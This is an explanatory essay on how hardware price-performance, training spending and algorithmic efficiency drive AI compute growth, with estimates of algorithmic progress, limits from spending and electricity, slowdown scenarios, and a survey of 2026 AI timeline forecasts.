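Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a tenth to a sixth of the recent growth in effective computation, the quantity Cotra used to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Most of the growth came from companies spending more on each training run and improving their algorithms and data. But spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. Once it slows to the economy's pace, training computation will grow only a little faster than hardware gets cheaper. Forecasters disagree about how much that would slow AI progress.

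### Money, hardware and algorithms

Two equations split the growth into its parts:

training computation = money spent on computing × computation per dollar

effective computation = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

Growth in training computation is growth in hardware price-performance multiplied by growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its latest figure for price-performance is growth of 1.49 times a year, with an interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 3.4, which has to come from spending. If hardware improved only 1.4 times a year, the factor would be 3.6. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which is close to both figures.

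Spending here means the part of a computer cluster's cost that one training run uses up. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips counts as twice the spending, even if the company buys nothing new.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow about 3,000 times more training computation. At Epoch's rate, cheaper hardware would supply a factor of about seven. Higher spending would have to supply the remaining factor of about 400, raising the cost of a $500 million training run to about $200 billion.

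Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into three factors. Each year since 2018, the chips in large training runs have become 1.41 times as fast, developers have used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs have lasted 1.53 times as long. Chip speed has grown at close to the same rate as price-performance, but the two measures differ because a chip that is twice as fast may also cost twice as much.

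Cheaper hardware's share of recent AI progress depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table below uses growth factors of 5 for training computation and 1.49 for hardware. It measures shares in doublings, so a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective computation per year | Cheaper hardware | Spending | Algorithms |
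|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 7% | 21% | 72% |

Cheaper hardware has contributed more to growth in the industry's total computing power than to growth in the largest training runs. By Epoch's sales figures, buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, or 1.6 times as much. They also got 1.9 times as much performance per dollar in 2025, so better chips contributed more than half of that year's growth in total computing power. In 2024, higher spending contributed most of the growth, since spending tripled while performance per dollar rose 23 percent.

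### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by working out how much less computation newer models need for the same result, much as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet.

The threefold rate that Alexander used comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, which looked at language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the study's authors, reports that, with updated data, the study's interval is 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study falsely assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times lower.

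Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled another problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as Nordhaus linked clerks to modern chips through the VAX. Epoch's Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of this measure.

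To get from capability to algorithms, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, which were used because Meta trained the members of each family in the same way at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

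The estimate's weak point is k, because it appears in an exponent. The annual gain is fourfold using k from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues found no reason for the difference, and their full range of estimates runs from no progress to a fiftyfold gain.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It measures how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of capability shrank, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

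These numbers are for matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, called distillation, and the small model then needs far less training of its own. This reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't let a developer reach new ones with the same computation. A forecast of the first human-level AI needs the rate of progress at the frontier, so 60-fold is probably much too high. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and some were probably trained on the questions.

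### Did the algorithms improve, or the data and the scale?

If methods became ten times more efficient every year, they would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe in its review, because the two models have rather similar designs.

Better data may account for much of the gain. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, and increasingly with text that other models wrote for training. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in openly available training text, and finds that the data contributed more. It also calls it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

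Alternatively, a few inventions may have become more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models and removing one improvement at a time. All the refinements made to the transformer since 2017 together reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale, from about 8-fold at the lower performance level tested to 29-fold at the higher one.

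Extended to the training runs of 2023, their results give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's finding that models should train on more data
- 2.6-fold from everything else, some of it taken from other studies

The first two account for 88 percent of the gain, measured in doublings, and both depend on scale. The overall rate is 2.1-fold a year, well below the 2024 study's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms might have improved just 20-fold in a decade for someone who trained only tiny models, which is less than hardware did.

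The result for 2023 is a bold extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTMs in the experiments used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, and there were no experiments on data. Still, the finding changes the meaning of the table of shares. If an invention helps only in large training runs, part of the gain credited to algorithms is due to the computation that made those runs possible. Algorithmic progress would also slow when growth in computation slows.

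| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark index and Llama families | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models | 2.1 times | none given |
| MIRI | Smallest run at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review | Judgement, including later training stages | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

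### How long can spending keep growing?

The four largest cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. By early 2026 such spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI. If spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would equal the annual output of the United States, roughly $30 trillion, in about six and a half years, so its growth has to slow well before then.

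The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share doubles every year. That share is still small. The chips sold in 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. Running for a year at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over 300 times what Grok 4's training took. The share could double eight times before one run needed all of a year's new chips, but no company owns close to all of them, so any one company would reach its limit sooner.

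Longer training runs will stop helping even sooner. If run length grows 1.53-fold a year, runs will go from 100 days to a year in three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum. A developer who starts later can use newer chips and better methods, and may overtake one who started earlier. If computing power per dollar and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year, the best length for a run that can't switch to newer chips and methods partway through is about eight months. Once runs stop getting longer, Epoch expects the computing power used for frontier training to grow about 2.4-fold a year, hardly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

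**Electricity** constrains data centres more through its supply than its price, since it is a small part of their cost. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. The largest known is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase over Colossus 2 of just over twofold a year. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so companies have already started most of those that could be running in 2028.

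Once a training run uses a whole one-gigawatt site, fivefold annual growth in computation would soon become difficult to power. If runs stop getting longer and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, a run would need 13 gigawatts two years later and nearly 600 after five years. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average.

### How far would a slowdown delay AI?

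If spending on training only kept pace with the economy, training computation would grow about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with about seventeen months at the recent rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts a similar slowdown, with growth three to four times slower after 2027–2029. Repeating the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* adds that developers may run out of good text between 2028 and 2031, at about the time the industry has to wait for new chip factories.

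In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how long slower growth in computation would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is shorter when the AI has to succeed more reliably. They assume that the horizon depends on effective computation, and that the computing power available for experiments determines how fast researchers improve algorithms. Computation and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions the two rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation also halves that of the horizon.

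If OpenAI's spending follows its own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after growth slows.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons lengthened with training computation at similar rates in both, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This is decent evidence that computation lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay the same, but not that algorithms themselves depend on computation, the assumption that makes the delay so long.

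Recent AI progress has not closely followed growth in training computation. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities had improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR's data suggest that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from seven months to about four. Growth in training computation did not speed up to match. Reasoning models probably caused the acceleration, and another such method could partly offset a later slowdown in the growth of computation.

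Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, partly for a different reason. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a language model's error takes a million times more computation, and that developers had already made one such increase but probably couldn't make two more. He has similar doubts about letting models reason for longer. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 cost a huge amount to run on a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models.

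In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected the "appreciable slowing" in 2027 or later. He said that a lot of new computing power was about to come into use, and that METR's time horizons could keep rising because the tests take little account of cost. He also expected training by trial and error to help mainly with tasks whose answers a computer can check.

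### Could better algorithms make up the loss?

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* responds that even if spending only keeps pace with the economy, algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware improving 1.4-fold would still raise effective computation tenfold every 1.6 years. This is right if algorithms keep improving threefold a year after spending growth slows. The table below shows how the result depends on that rate, using 1.49-fold annual hardware improvement and constant spending in every row but the first.

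| Case | Effective computation per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending still grows as now, algorithms 3 times a year | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms still 3 times a year | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms slow in proportion to computation | 2 times | 10 years |
| Spending flat, AI-run research doubles the pace of algorithms | 13 times | 2.7 years |

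Whitfill and colleagues assume what the third row shows, and the experiments of Gundlach and Fogelson's team also support it. The last row shows that AI systems could cancel the slowdown by making algorithms improve twice as fast, without transforming research.

Some researchers expect much more than that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems keep improving the software that runs them, causing an intelligence explosion without better hardware. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how much more efficient software becomes each time the total amount of research doubles. If a doubling makes software four times as efficient, the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If it raises efficiency by only 40 percent, each round adds less than the last and the loop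 fades. The dividing line is a doubling of efficiency, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

Forethought argues that limits on hardware become irrelevant if the loop takes off. The best objection is that researchers need large computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Training data could also run short, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow the loop without stopping it.

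In its review, Epoch considers such an explosion possible but unlikely. A tenfold rate of software progress suggests higher returns to research than older estimates did. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less to it, and the returns are lower than that rate suggests.

### What forecasters rely on in 2026

Forecasters now mostly extrapolate what AI systems can do and treat hardware as something that might change the trend. The simplest forecasts leave hardware out. Ho and colleagues extended their capability scale in a straight line to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that the method does not account for what drives the trend, including growth in computation.

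The AI Futures Project relied on METR's time horizons until its summer 2026 update, when it added two other measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The project gives the most weight to the other, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Its milestone is still the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.

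Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, starts from an uplift of 2. He assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months and expects an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

The starting value for the uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees at Anthropic estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 makes Kokotajlo's date almost a year later, and starting from 4 makes it eight months earlier.

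This sum leaves out hardware. The project's full model includes it, because capability there depends on effective computation, and both computation and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years. Since the summer update, the model also accounts for the training needed to put a software improvement to use, which makes a very fast take-off less likely. Hardware therefore has little effect on the project's central date, but a hardware slowdown would push the later half of its range further out.

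### The range of dates

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The dates moved slightly earlier again in the summer. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the chance at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, because he thought the model's 70 and nearly 90 percent were too confident. All the summer forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments holding it back.

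The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence requires an AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

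| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Not clearly stated |
| Ho and colleagues | Tasks of about 17 weeks | October 2028 | The recent trend continues |
| Halstead, summer 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long tasks, half the time | 2033 | OpenAI's projected spending, no software-only loop |
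| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The dates in the first and last rows are 22 years apart, but both could be right. Programming is one occupation, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work. Accounting for the conditions also widens the gap. Multiplying the panel's 80 percent by a half gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the experts' median would be later without the condition.

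Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after the automated coder. If AI researchers can keep improving software on existing chips, the more demanding milestone could follow within a few years, and the price of hardware would matter little. If they need ever larger experiments, they will have to wait for new data centres and power stations, and a date in the 2040s becomes much easier to defend.
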